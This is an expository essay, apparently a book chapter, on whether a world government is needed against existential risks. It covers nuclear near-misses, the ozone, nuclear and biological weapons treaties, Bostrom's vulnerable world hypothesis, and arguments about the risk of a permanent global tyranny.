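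On 9 November 1979, computers at the American air defence command displayed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked the warning against other sensors and within minutes found no sign of an attack, so the safeguards worked much as their designers had intended. On 26 September 1983, at a time of severe tension, a new Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for launches and reported five American missiles in flight. A great deal depended on the judgement of the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, who reported a false alarm because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles.

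Beard and Bronson cite a 2013 study that put the chance of a nuclear war between 1945 and 2011 at 61%, or about 1.4% a year if spread evenly over the period. They warn that it is probably too early to say what the chances were, and that nobody may ever know. A nuclear war could involve anything from a single explosion to thousands, so the chance of an existential catastrophe must have been lower than the chance of war.

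The absence of a nuclear war since 1949 is weak evidence that the annual risk was 0.1% rather than 1%. The chance of 77 years without one would be 93% at the lower risk and 46% at the higher, so the record favours the lower by only about two to one. It is strong evidence against risks much above 3.8% a year, since even at 3.8% the chance would be 5%.

Survival is even harder to interpret when the catastrophe would kill everyone. If a thousand planets like Earth each had a 61% chance of destroying themselves during their first nuclear century, about 390 would survive. Historians on those planets would find an unbroken record of survival, just as historians on perfectly safe planets would. A historian who knows only that her planet has survived cannot simply count each past year as a successful test of its safety, because she could never have observed a failure.

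Philosophers disagree about how strong humanity's survival is as evidence of safety. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, yet he would be right to suspect that they had meant to miss. By the same reasoning, humanity's survival could still be evidence of safety. People's inability to observe their own extinction is also less of a problem for nuclear war, since most such wars would leave survivors to record them. Near-misses are useful evidence because people survive them, though governments may keep them secret. Arkhipov's intervention, for example, remained largely unknown until 2002.

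This evidence refutes the strongest form of the 1945 argument, that without a world authority a nuclear catastrophe would soon follow. Russell's claim that war would come sooner or later could still be true, because he gave no date. At a risk of 1.4% a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for another 77 years is only about one in three. But even if that risk is intolerable, a world authority would not necessarily have been safer. The one Baruch proposed would have placed plants capable of supplying bombs in many countries, and any of those countries might have seized the plants on its territory.

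The deadline was also less final than it had seemed. After 1949 nobody could prevent a nuclear arms race, and no government has since handed its nuclear industry to an international owner. But the United States and the Soviet Union, as rival nuclear powers, still negotiated limits on tests, an agreement not to spread the weapons and, eventually, the dismantling of most of their warheads.

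## Ozone, nuclear and biological weapons: treaties without a world government

The third step in the case for a world government is the claim that only an authority above states can contain a global danger. Governments have tried to contain three such dangers by treaty. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 limits the spread of nuclear weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons. The ozone treaty has largely worked, and the nuclear treaty has partly worked. Nobody can say how well the biological treaty is working, because it has no inspectors.

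### The Montreal Protocol

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, would drift upwards and release chlorine that destroys ozone. In May 1985 British scientists reported that the springtime ozone over Antarctica had thinned by more than a third. A later NASA simulation found that if CFC production had kept growing by 3% a year, about two thirds of the world's ozone would have been gone by 2065. That would have been a global disaster, though probably not an existential one.

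Every country benefits when any country stops making CFCs, so each had an incentive to free ride. But a small number of chemical companies made nearly all the CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, made about a quarter. Substitutes existed for some uses, and the companies could develop others once they knew there would be a market. The United States also had good reason to act alone. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that if the country cut CFCs alone, Americans would gain about $1.4 trillion, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths, at a cost of $21 billion. The United States was therefore like the large country in the earlier ten-country model, which gains more from its own cut than it pays.

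The Protocol made staying out expensive for countries with less to gain. Members may not trade in CFCs with non-members, and the limits extend to products such as refrigerators. Each new member therefore shrank the market left to outsiders, whereas in the model the five countries outside the agreement had no reason to join. The Protocol also gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the richer members agreed to set up a fund to cover the added cost of switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

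The 1987 text only required members to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to end it by 2000, and in 1992 the rich countries brought their own date forward to 1996. A two-thirds majority can tighten the schedule for any chemical already on the list, and the new schedule also binds countries that vote against it. This is a narrow supranational power, and members have not needed it because they have always agreed by consensus. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which each country ratifies for itself. The Kigali Amendment, for example, covers a group of CFC substitutes that do not deplete the ozone layer but warm the climate. According to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), 164 parties have ratified it, and it should prevent up to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100.

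Every country has ratified the Protocol itself. WMO reports in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* that the level of ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way to where it was before the ozone hole. According to the 2022 scientific assessment, the ozone layer is expected to recover to its 1980 state by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if current policies continue. NOAA, the US oceanic and atmospheric agency, lists the next assessment for the end of December 2026.

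The Montreal Protocol took effect in January 1989, less than four years after the discovery of the ozone hole. Governments can therefore build an effective institution in roughly the time that remains before 2030. But they had been discussing CFCs since the 1970s, and the ozone layer will take most of a century to recover.

### Who was making CFC-11?

The Protocol has no inspectors of its own and relies on countries to report what they produce. Its members had agreed to end all CFC production by 2010, and reported production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, had been close to zero since 2006. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found strong evidence that somebody was still making it.

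The concentration of CFC-11 in the air had been falling steadily, but after 2012 it fell only about half as fast. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres grew by half over the same period, which pointed to a source in the north. At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, air samples rich in CFC-11 began to contain higher levels of other industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large amounts. Tracing the winds backwards also pointed to eastern Asia.

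Old foam leaks CFC-11 for decades, so some emissions were expected. But they rose by about a quarter, from an average of about 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002 to 2012 to about 67,000 in 2014 to 2016, although changes in atmospheric circulation might account for up to half of that rise. Montzka and colleagues considered whether the demolition of old buildings was releasing the gas. But that would have happened first in rich countries, which had used most of the CFC-11, and American emissions were falling. The most likely explanation was new, unreported production.

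Researchers measuring nearer the source then attributed at least 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China. Campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a non-profit group, contacted Chinese foam makers, and 18 companies admitted using the gas. The Chinese government carried out inspections in 2018 and 2019 and announced stricter enforcement. Global emissions fell by about 26% between 2018 and 2019, returning to roughly their earlier level. Researchers have not explained why Chinese inspectors found far less illegal production than the atmospheric data implied, nor have they located the source of the rest of the increase.

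Scientists took more than five years to discover the violation, and the foam made in the meantime will keep leaking. But the damage to the ozone layer should be small if the illegal production has stopped. The treaty could survive slow detection because each extra tonne does only a little harm.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had tested nuclear weapons before 1967, and the treaty let them keep their weapons in exchange for a promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes if they accept inspections.

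The inspectors come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. Each country declares its nuclear material, and the inspectors check the declaration by weighing and sampling the material. They leave seals and cameras that show whether anyone has moved it between visits. They look for losses big enough to make a bomb, which the agency puts at 8 kilograms for plutonium. Several draft AI treaties use the IAEA as a model.

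Auditing a country's declaration does not reveal what the country left out. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they visited regularly. The IAEA responded with an additional agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites at short notice and swab surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium. But countries choose whether to accept it, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

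Inspectors also cannot measure intentions. The American consultants whose work led to the Baruch Plan warned in 1946 that national uranium plants would cause this problem, but the NPT allows them. Iran enriched uranium to 60%, far beyond what ordinary power stations need, while insisting that its programme was peaceful. When the IAEA finds a violation, it can report the country to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a penalty. A country can also leave the treaty with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

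Despite these weaknesses, the world does not have the 15 to 25 nuclear powers that President Kennedy feared in 1963. It has nine, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). They are the original five, plus India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which left it.

It is hard to say how much credit the treaty deserves. Kennedy was describing only a possibility. American promises of protection gave West Germany and Japan less reason to want a bomb, and American pressure stopped secret weapons work in South Korea and Taiwan. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Still, the treaty helped in a way that alliances could not, because inspections gave a country some assurance that its neighbours were not building bombs either.

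The five original nuclear powers have kept their side of the bargain much less well. The nine nuclear states had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90% of them American or Russian. New START, the last treaty limiting those two arsenals, expired in February 2026. An early draft for that spring's NPT review conference included a call for both countries to negotiate a successor, but Geo News reports that the call was removed by the end.

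The conference failed anyway. Members normally meet every five years to review the treaty, and they last agreed on a final document in 2010, according to Jiji Press's *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). Such a document needs everyone's consent. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that diplomats from 130 states talked for four weeks, and that a sentence about Iran was an important cause of the deadlock. The United States insisted on a statement that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and also objected that the drafters had removed a condemnation of American and Israeli attacks on its IAEA-safeguarded nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime".

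Mark Goodman was less inclined to blame the treaty as a whole. In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026), he pointed out that the 2015, 2022 and 2026 conferences each deadlocked over a single regional issue, and he thinks review conferences should not focus on such issues. The failure did not cancel any member's obligations or end inspections, and members still expressed general support for the treaty. But Iran's experience could weaken that support, since a country that accepted inspectors and was then bombed may see less benefit in staying in.

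### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and has 189 members. It has no binding verification system, as La Nouvelle Tribune explains in *Armes biologiques* (2026), and members exchange only voluntary yearly declarations about their civilian work. Inspection would be difficult anyway, because a factory can grow anthrax in the same tanks it uses for vaccines, and staff can clean the tanks before a visitor arrives. A country also doesn't need to keep a stockpile, because a small sample can grow into a large quantity within weeks. When the treaty was signed in 1972, few governments insisted on inspections. The United States had already given up its biological weapons, partly because it thought they had little military value.

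The Soviet Union helped draft the convention, then expanded its weapons programme after signing it. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that passed for civilian. Tens of thousands of people worked in the wider programme, which prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. It was the largest biological weapons programme in history, and it violated the treaty for almost all of the treaty's first two decades.

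In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found the explanation plausible. The biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues refuted it in 1994, after visiting the city and mapping the victims' movements, which showed that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Wind helped expose the violation, as it did with CFC-11, but only because the anthrax had leaked by accident. Western governments learned the scale of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat director who defected to Britain in 1989.

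Without inspections, an innocent country cannot easily clear itself. In April 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, accused the United States and its allies of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention at more than 300 laboratories worldwide. He offered no documentary evidence, according to La Nouvelle Tribune. The convention's members have no agreed body of inspectors to visit the laboratories and publish what they find.

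From 1995 to 2001 members negotiated an inspection agreement, until the United States said it could not accept one. The negotiators worked by consensus, so the talks stopped. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) argues that without the consensus rule the other countries could have continued, as some wanted to. The result might have been inspections in most of the world but none in the United States, where much of the relevant industry is.

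Another working group has been preparing proposals since the 2022 review conference. According to the United Nations (2026), its mandate includes "possible legally-binding measures". When its December 2025 session ended, the group had agreed on about half of its draft report, which had grown from 29 pages to 33. According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), by the end of its August 2026 session the group had only five negotiating days left before it must report to a review conference in 2027. Members had moved closer on a mechanism for following new science but still disagreed over controls on transfers of biological materials and technology.

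Even a successful report would not start any inspections. According to CBW Events (2025), one proposal under discussion in December 2025 was an open-ended working group on compliance and verification. The group would restart talks on the subject a quarter-century after the previous ones collapsed.

### When treaties work

Four conditions help to explain the differences between the three treaties.

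| Condition | Ozone | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | A few chemical companies at first | A few dozen states with enough industry | Most states and many laboratories |
| Cost of restraint | Low once substitutes existed | High for a state that fears attack | Low for most armies, but the Soviet leaders disagreed |
| Visibility of cheating | High, but detection took years | Fairly high, since the work needs large plants and leaves traces | Low |
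| Harm from one cheat | Small and gradual | Potentially millions of deaths, and neighbours may arm too | Between no deaths and a worldwide epidemic |

Three treaties are too few to show which condition matters most. Scholars disagree even about the Montreal Protocol. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has emphasised that the United States stood to gain from acting alone, while the economist Scott Barrett puts more weight on the trade limits. Both could be right, since a country with much to gain may start a treaty and trade limits may then persuade others to join.

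Governments can also change some of the conditions. The ozone fund helped poorer countries pay for restraint, and the trade limits made it more expensive to refuse. The Paris Agreement on climate change has no comparable trade limits. Technology can make conditions worse. Kinninmont, Miotto and colleagues point out in *How to save the world*, a handbook from the European Leadership Network, that people can now buy cheap synthetic biology tools in online marketplaces. A treaty among governments does little about those buyers unless each government polices its own territory.

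Inspectors need to find a violation early enough for other countries to stop it before it does irreparable damage. Five years was soon enough to find the makers of CFC-11, but it would be far too late for an engineered epidemic.

World federalists can reply that this record is not good enough. Nine nuclear powers are better than 25, but it took only one government to build Biopreparat. A treaty that nearly always works will eventually fail, which is too dangerous if a single violation could end civilisation. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that ten groups secretly try to build a weapon that could do this during a century, and that treaty inspectors have a 90% chance of stopping each one. The chance that at least one group succeeds is then 65%. Federalists argue that a world government would be better at stopping them. If it had a 99% chance of stopping each group, the chance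 that at least one succeeds would fall to about 10%.

A world government would have some advantages as an inspector. Its officers could enter any laboratory without the host country's permission, no permanent member could veto a penalty, and no country could withdraw, as North Korea did. It would help most against violators like the Soviet Union, whose army and borders protected its secret laboratories.

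But people can hide dangerous activity from a government too. The foam makers in China were breaking the law of a powerful state with a large police force, and foreign scientists noticed the gas before Chinese inspectors acted. In Japan, the religious sect Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993. The attack failed for several reasons, including a harmless vaccine strain, too few spores and a clogged sprayer. The police did not stop the sect before it released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway two years later. A world government with legal authority to search any laboratory would still need to find out which ones to search.

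Some federalists planned for this. In *World Peace through World Law* (1958), the American lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn proposed to disarm every state and give the United Nations a police force of at least 200,000, an inspection service, and a reserve of nuclear weapons in case a country had hidden its own. This world authority would have had to search for hidden weapons, just as a treaty's inspectors do, and nobody outside it could have inspected its nuclear reserve. A whistleblower would also have had no country outside its reach to flee to, whereas Pasechnik could expose Biopreparat because he could flee to another country.

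## Bostrom's vulnerable world, and the risk of global tyranny

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considered how governments could find would-be attackers in time if a new technology let almost anyone destroy a city. He described a world in which everybody wears a camera, and a global institution strong enough to overrule any state. He thought people might one day need both to survive, but he did not recommend building either. Critics answer that such an institution could become a tyranny that nobody could overthrow or escape, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

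### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have never drawn one, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. They also cannot put a ball back, because nobody can un-invent a technology.

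Bostrom's main example starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. An atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world where one needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. The American consultants of 1946 had considered the same possibility, writing that control would be vastly harder if clay or iron could replace uranium.

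In this "easy nukes" scenario, Szilard wants to keep his discovery secret. But he can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and each explanation spreads the secret. If the government closes the physics departments, the dismissed students and lecturers will wonder what the danger is, and some will work it out. Scientists abroad will make the discovery independently. Eventually people start to blow up cities, out of hatred, for ransom or to see what happens. In Bostrom's optimistic version, governments then confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and execute offenders on the spot. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can assemble a bomb any more.

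The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. In Bostrom's more exact wording, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless people have sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is his name for the present world order, and it has three features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
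- **Limited global governance.** There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when states' vital security interests are involved.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Today 15% would be about 1.2 billion people. The survivors might still recover, so a black ball in this sense need not be an existential risk. Bostrom chose the lower threshold because he thought a disaster well short of extinction could justify drastic countermeasures. He also mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis that covers only existential catastrophes, and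 anyone arguing for world government as a defence against extinction needs that version.

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He and Matthew van der Merwe repeated this position in a later Aeon essay, *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet*. The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, poisons, germs or computer hacking. He also worried that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that people choose bad policies when they reason from very unlikely extremes. His request for data is fair to anyone who claims that the danger is steadily growing, but it is a weaker answer to Bostrom. A black ball could appear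 suddenly, with no trend beforehand, which also makes the hypothesis very hard to refute.

### Which dangers need which remedy

Bostrom sorts possible black balls by how they would cause devastation, and the remedy depends on the cause.

| Type | Bostrom's example | How the devastation happens | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | A few malicious people can cause mass destruction | Preventive policing in every country, and global governance if some countries refuse |
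| 2a | Safe first strike | Powerful states have strong reasons to do something devastating | Global governance |
| 2b | Worse global warming | A great many people each gain by doing a little damage | Global governance, plus closer policing if the damage is hard to observe |
| 0 | Surprising strangelets | People use a technology in good faith without seeing its hidden danger | More caution, if everyone who has the technology is cautious |

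Easy nukes would be dangerous because somebody would want to use them. The danger also depends on how much damage each attack could do. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small atomic bomb, most cities might survive. If the same team could make a virus that kills billions, a single success would be enough to bring down civilisation, and Bostrom thinks this would probably happen within a few years. The threat of punishment does not stop people who are willing to die. Persuading people not to attack would not help much either, because some technologies would need only one attacker. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%.

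In "safe first strike", the states themselves are the danger. During the Cold War, each superpower could retaliate after a surprise attack, largely because its missile submarines were hard to find. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. Whichever side struck first would have survived almost unharmed, so each would have feared that the other was about to strike. Better policing at home would not have helped, and might have made matters worse, since efficient modern states used their powers of taxation and conscription to fight the bloodiest wars in history. Bostrom thinks a race to build superintelligence could be a real case of this type, if a developer had to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to somebody more reckless.

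Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario exaggerates the free-rider problem by supposing that the planet warms by 15 or 20 °C, where a typical forecast is about 3 °C. Dangerous emissions build up slowly, so governments could punish polluters afterwards and would not have to watch everyone in real time. But some states would leave the costly cuts to others, and a global institution would have to compel them.

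The last type is an accident that cooperation could not prevent unless people noticed the danger. In 1954 American scientists predicted that their Castle Bravo bomb would explode with the force of about 6 million tonnes of TNT. It reached 15 million because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would not contribute. Bostrom describes a far less likely accident, in which a physics experiment creates strangelets that convert the whole planet into an exotic kind of matter.

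An engineered virus could require both remedies. Every state would have to police its own laboratories and people, and if even one refused, everyone would be in danger. Bostrom accepts that a state might refuse for admirable reasons, such as a constitutional right to privacy, but he thinks other states would still have good reason to complain.

Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. AI software analyses the recordings as they arrive and alerts an officer to suspicious activity. The officer can then question the wearer or send a drone or the police. Bostrom calculates that if this cost $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1% of world output. He also suggests much milder measures, such as background checks on laboratory staff and a rule that only a few closely monitored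 companies may synthesise DNA. These would protect against some black balls but not all.

Surveillance on this scale would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning. A government might therefore have to build the system in advance and keep it on standby. Bostrom concedes that this would create some risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later ruler would only have to switch the system on.

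### Less than a world government, and more than a treaty

Bostrom uses "global governance" to mean something much stronger than the treaties and organisations the term usually describes. His version must work even when a state has powerful reasons to cheat or refuse to join. The Non-Proliferation Treaty would fail this test, since North Korea left it and Israel never signed it.

But the institution would need only a few powers. It would have to prevent wars between great powers, stop arms races in weapons of mass destruction, regulate the most dangerous technologies and handle the worst tragedies of the commons. States could keep all other powers. Under the hypothesis, a superpower could also fill this role without other states' agreement, if it could impose a rescue plan on them in an emergency. Bostrom's requirement is therefore closer to his idea of a singleton, a world order with one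 decision-maker at the top, than to a world republic with a parliament and courts.

An authority with no say over taxes or schools could still, in practice, differ very little from a world government. To prevent any one person from releasing a virus, it would have to ensure that every state monitored its people continuously, even in their homes, whatever that state's laws and courts decided.

Bostrom treats the hypothesis as a reason in favour of both remedies, one that grows stronger as the hypothesis becomes more probable. He leaves open whether either is desirable all things considered, because he has not weighed the reasons against them, though he lists several. Despots could use surveillance to protect themselves from rebellion, and a majority could use it to suppress unpopular ways of life. A world government captured by a harmful ideology might never permit the experiments that would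 show people a better way to live. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, called Bostrom's plan a one-size-fits-all antidote, but a commenter pointed out that he had discussed these dangers himself.

### A tyranny without neighbours

Kant preferred a voluntary league of free states to a universal monarchy, which he thought would become a "soulless despotism" and end in anarchy. He also thought differences of language and religion would help keep peoples from merging. A despotism that collapses is a temporary disaster, so anyone who considers world government an existential risk has to explain why a global despotism would last when so many others have fallen.

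The economist Bryan Caplan tried to do so in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. In highlights he posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan observed that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. The Soviet state killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao died, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives and began to introduce markets.

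Caplan blamed these regimes' short lives partly on succession, because the next generation of leaders often lacked the founder's zeal. He also pointed to freer countries, which showed rulers and subjects how much better people could live, took in those who fled, and were military rivals that a stagnant economy could not match. About 2.7 million people left East Germany before the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. A totalitarian world state would have no freer neighbors, so its people could grow poorer for centuries with nowhere to flee and nothing to compare their lives with, and no foreign army would threaten it. Caplan added that new technology might also solve the succession problem, for instance by keeping a dictator alive much longer or helping him choose a loyal heir.

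Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand more at 5%, according to Econlib (2008). In the chapter, this estimate depends heavily on the number of independent countries. If that number does not fall, the estimate drops to 0.1%. If it falls to one, the estimate rises to 25%. He admitted that the answers involved guesswork, and they are not based on a body of data.

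The gap between 0.1% and 25% also exaggerates the effect of deciding to found a world government. The 25% covers every way the world might end up with one country, including conquest by a dictator. A federation that democratic states formed by consent would presumably start out safer, although a thousand years is a long time for it to stay democratic. Caplan warned that people who turn to world government to prevent catastrophes could easily bring about a worse one, and he argued that the history of totalitarianism shows the value of moderation and inaction. Bayesian Investor's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a review of the book, picks out a more awkward claim from its discussion of totalitarianism. Such regimes tend to be worse at seeing a disaster coming, but once they take a threat seriously they have some advantages in handling it.

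A world government could also do permanent harm without a tyrant. Hanson thinks people will probably create one eventually, and fears that it might decay, choose a policy that kills everyone, or forbid settling other planets. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, on Overcoming Bias, he writes that these dangers do not seem close. Today's forms of government become less competent and less accountable as they grow, so they would probably not hold a world state together for long. Kant also expected a badly run world government to fail.

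Hanson worries more about a competent world government with the wrong goal. He invented a system called futarchy, in which people vote on goals and betting markets choose the policies most likely to achieve them. If it worked as well as he hopes, it might be able to govern the whole world. A world futarchy with the goals of preserving itself and pleasing its residents might suppress every rival while humanity lived comfortably but declined towards extinction. Hanson also thinks a futarchy committed to a long-term goal that rules out collapse might save civilisation.

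*Dangers of Competent Governance*, a post on Overcoming Bias, proposes judging governance by preference, effectiveness and adaptiveness. A single world government looks weakest on adaptiveness. With many countries, a bad policy mostly harms the country that adopts it, and the others can see the result and avoid it. A world government would make its mistakes everywhere at once. If it had a 0.1% chance each year of choosing a fatal policy, it would have about a 63% chance of choosing one within a thousand years.

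Much of the disagreement between Bostrom and his critics is about whether a mistake is more likely to harm only those who make it or to kill everybody. Having many independent actors protects humanity from the first kind of mistake, but it is dangerous when a single actor can kill everybody, whether by mistake or through malice.

### Fear as the road to a world state

Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir, objects more to the politics that would produce a world government than to its design. *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist*, by the journalist Matthew d'Ancona, quotes Thiel's 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat. Thiel said that people who discuss existential risks should also consider a "one-world totalitarian state", because the "default political solution" to all these risks is "one-world governance". He expects the Antichrist,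 the final tyrant of Christian prophecy, to take power by talking constantly about catastrophe and offering to prevent it.

The figure has a political meaning for Thiel. In *Apocalypse Now*, a Hoover Institution interview transcript, he describes a type of person who seeks world domination and a one-world state, and suggests Nero and perhaps Napoleon as examples. In *The Pope and the Antichrist* (First Things, 2026), written with Sam Wolfe, he names climate change, AI and nuclear weapons among the "existential dangers" that young people understand and fear. He warns that "totalitarian peace and safety" come before the biblical apocalypse, but does not claim that these dangers are imaginary.

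Fortune (2026) objects that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel. Douthat asked in the interview whether a world tyrant would welcome the surveillance technology that Thiel has invested in. Thiel replied that he did not think he was helping to bring about such a ruler. Thiel's interests are a reason to examine his claim about the Antichrist carefully, but they do not make it false.

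The years after 1945 are a better test. Fear of the atomic bomb was intense and well founded, but the American movement for a world government soon shrank and governments kept their sovereignty, so a world state was not the default solution to that danger. Thiel's argument is stronger for individual countries. After an arsonist burned the German parliament building in February 1933, Hitler's government used the fear of a communist uprising to suspend civil liberties, and it never restored them.

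### Could safeguards prevent it?

To prevent a world dictatorship, world federalists would divide power between a world government and the states, and divide the world government itself into a parliament, an executive and courts, so that a would-be tyrant would have to capture all of them. States could keep their own police and perhaps some of their armies. But states strong enough to resist a tyrant could also resist inspectors. The consultants behind the Baruch Plan accepted this trade-off when they proposed spreading atomic plants among many countries, so that the others could rearm if one became an aggressor. A federation's national government can also take power from the states. Germany was a federation in July 1932, when the national government seized control of Prussia, by far the largest state, along with its police. The Nazis abolished the state parliaments in 1934.

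Another safeguard is a narrow mandate, which fits Bostrom's argument because he needs an authority only for a few extreme dangers. An agency that may inspect only biological laboratories or the largest computing centres has no obvious legal way to control newspapers. But mandates tend to grow. The US Constitution gives the federal government power over trade between the states, and in 1942 the Supreme Court held that this covered wheat a farmer grew to feed his own animals. American voters could still elect a different Congress, and the members of a world agency would need a similar way to restrain it.

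A sunset clause makes powers expire unless somebody renews them. The EU's economic sanctions on Russia, for example, lapse unless they are renewed every six months. Such a clause gives protection only if those who renew the powers are independent of those who hold them. Hitler's Enabling Act of March 1933, which let his cabinet make laws without parliament, was due to expire after four years. By 1937 the Nazis held every seat in parliament, which extended the act. Renewal rules can also be too strict. If any one state could end a world authority by refusing to renew it, that state could demand concessions at each renewal, and the controls on a deadly technology might lapse during a quarrel.

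Bostrom suggests dividing power over surveillance by technical means. Several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision, with names and faces removed where possible. He thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to a system that works well and is fairly hard to misuse, but he leaves open whether people could achieve this in practice.

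Defenders of a world government can also point out that tyranny could arise without one. A superpower could conquer its rivals, or the developer of a very powerful AI could come to rule without any vote or treaty. In George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, three totalitarian superstates share most of the world, and their endless war helps keep each regime in power. Bostrom adds that a careful surveillance project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of tyranny, if it prevented a reckless one begun in a panic after a disaster. So only the risk of tyranny that a world government would add counts against it. Caplan would still consider that added risk large, because he thought lasting totalitarian rule very unlikely while the world had as many countries as it has now.

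### Weighing extinction against tyranny

Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% without a world government and 5% with one, but the government adds a 5% chance of permanent tyranny, which would destroy 80% of the future's potential value. These figures are invented, but they make it possible to compare the two dangers.

Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures, each worth one point if it goes well and zero if it ends in extinction. Without a world government, ten end in extinction and ninety go well, for a total of 90. With one, five end in extinction, five end in tyranny and are worth 0.2 points each, and ninety go well, for a total of 91. The government adds five points by preventing extinctions and subtracts four through tyranny, for a net gain of one.

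In general, a world government is worth having on this measure if

reduction in extinction risk > added risk of tyranny × share of value that tyranny destroys.

With these figures, the added risk of tyranny has to stay below 6.25% (5% divided by 0.8). Small changes in the figures can reverse the result.

| Change to the example | Points gained | Points lost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 | +1 |
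| The government adds a 7% risk of tyranny | 5 | 5.6 | −0.6 |
| Extinction risk falls only to 7% | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Tyranny is as bad as extinction | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Half of the 5% risk of tyranny would exist anyway | 5 | 2 | +3 |
| The tyranny eventually falls, so it destroys only 10% of the value | 5 | 0.5 | +4.5 |

Nobody can estimate the chance of a permanent world tyranny to within two percentage points, so this kind of calculation cannot decide the question when the two risks are similar in size. It does show which facts matter most. If Kant was right that a world despotism would collapse, most of the objection disappears. If Caplan's 25% is right, a world government would mean a loss of 20 percentage points, twice what it could gain by eliminating the extinction risk.

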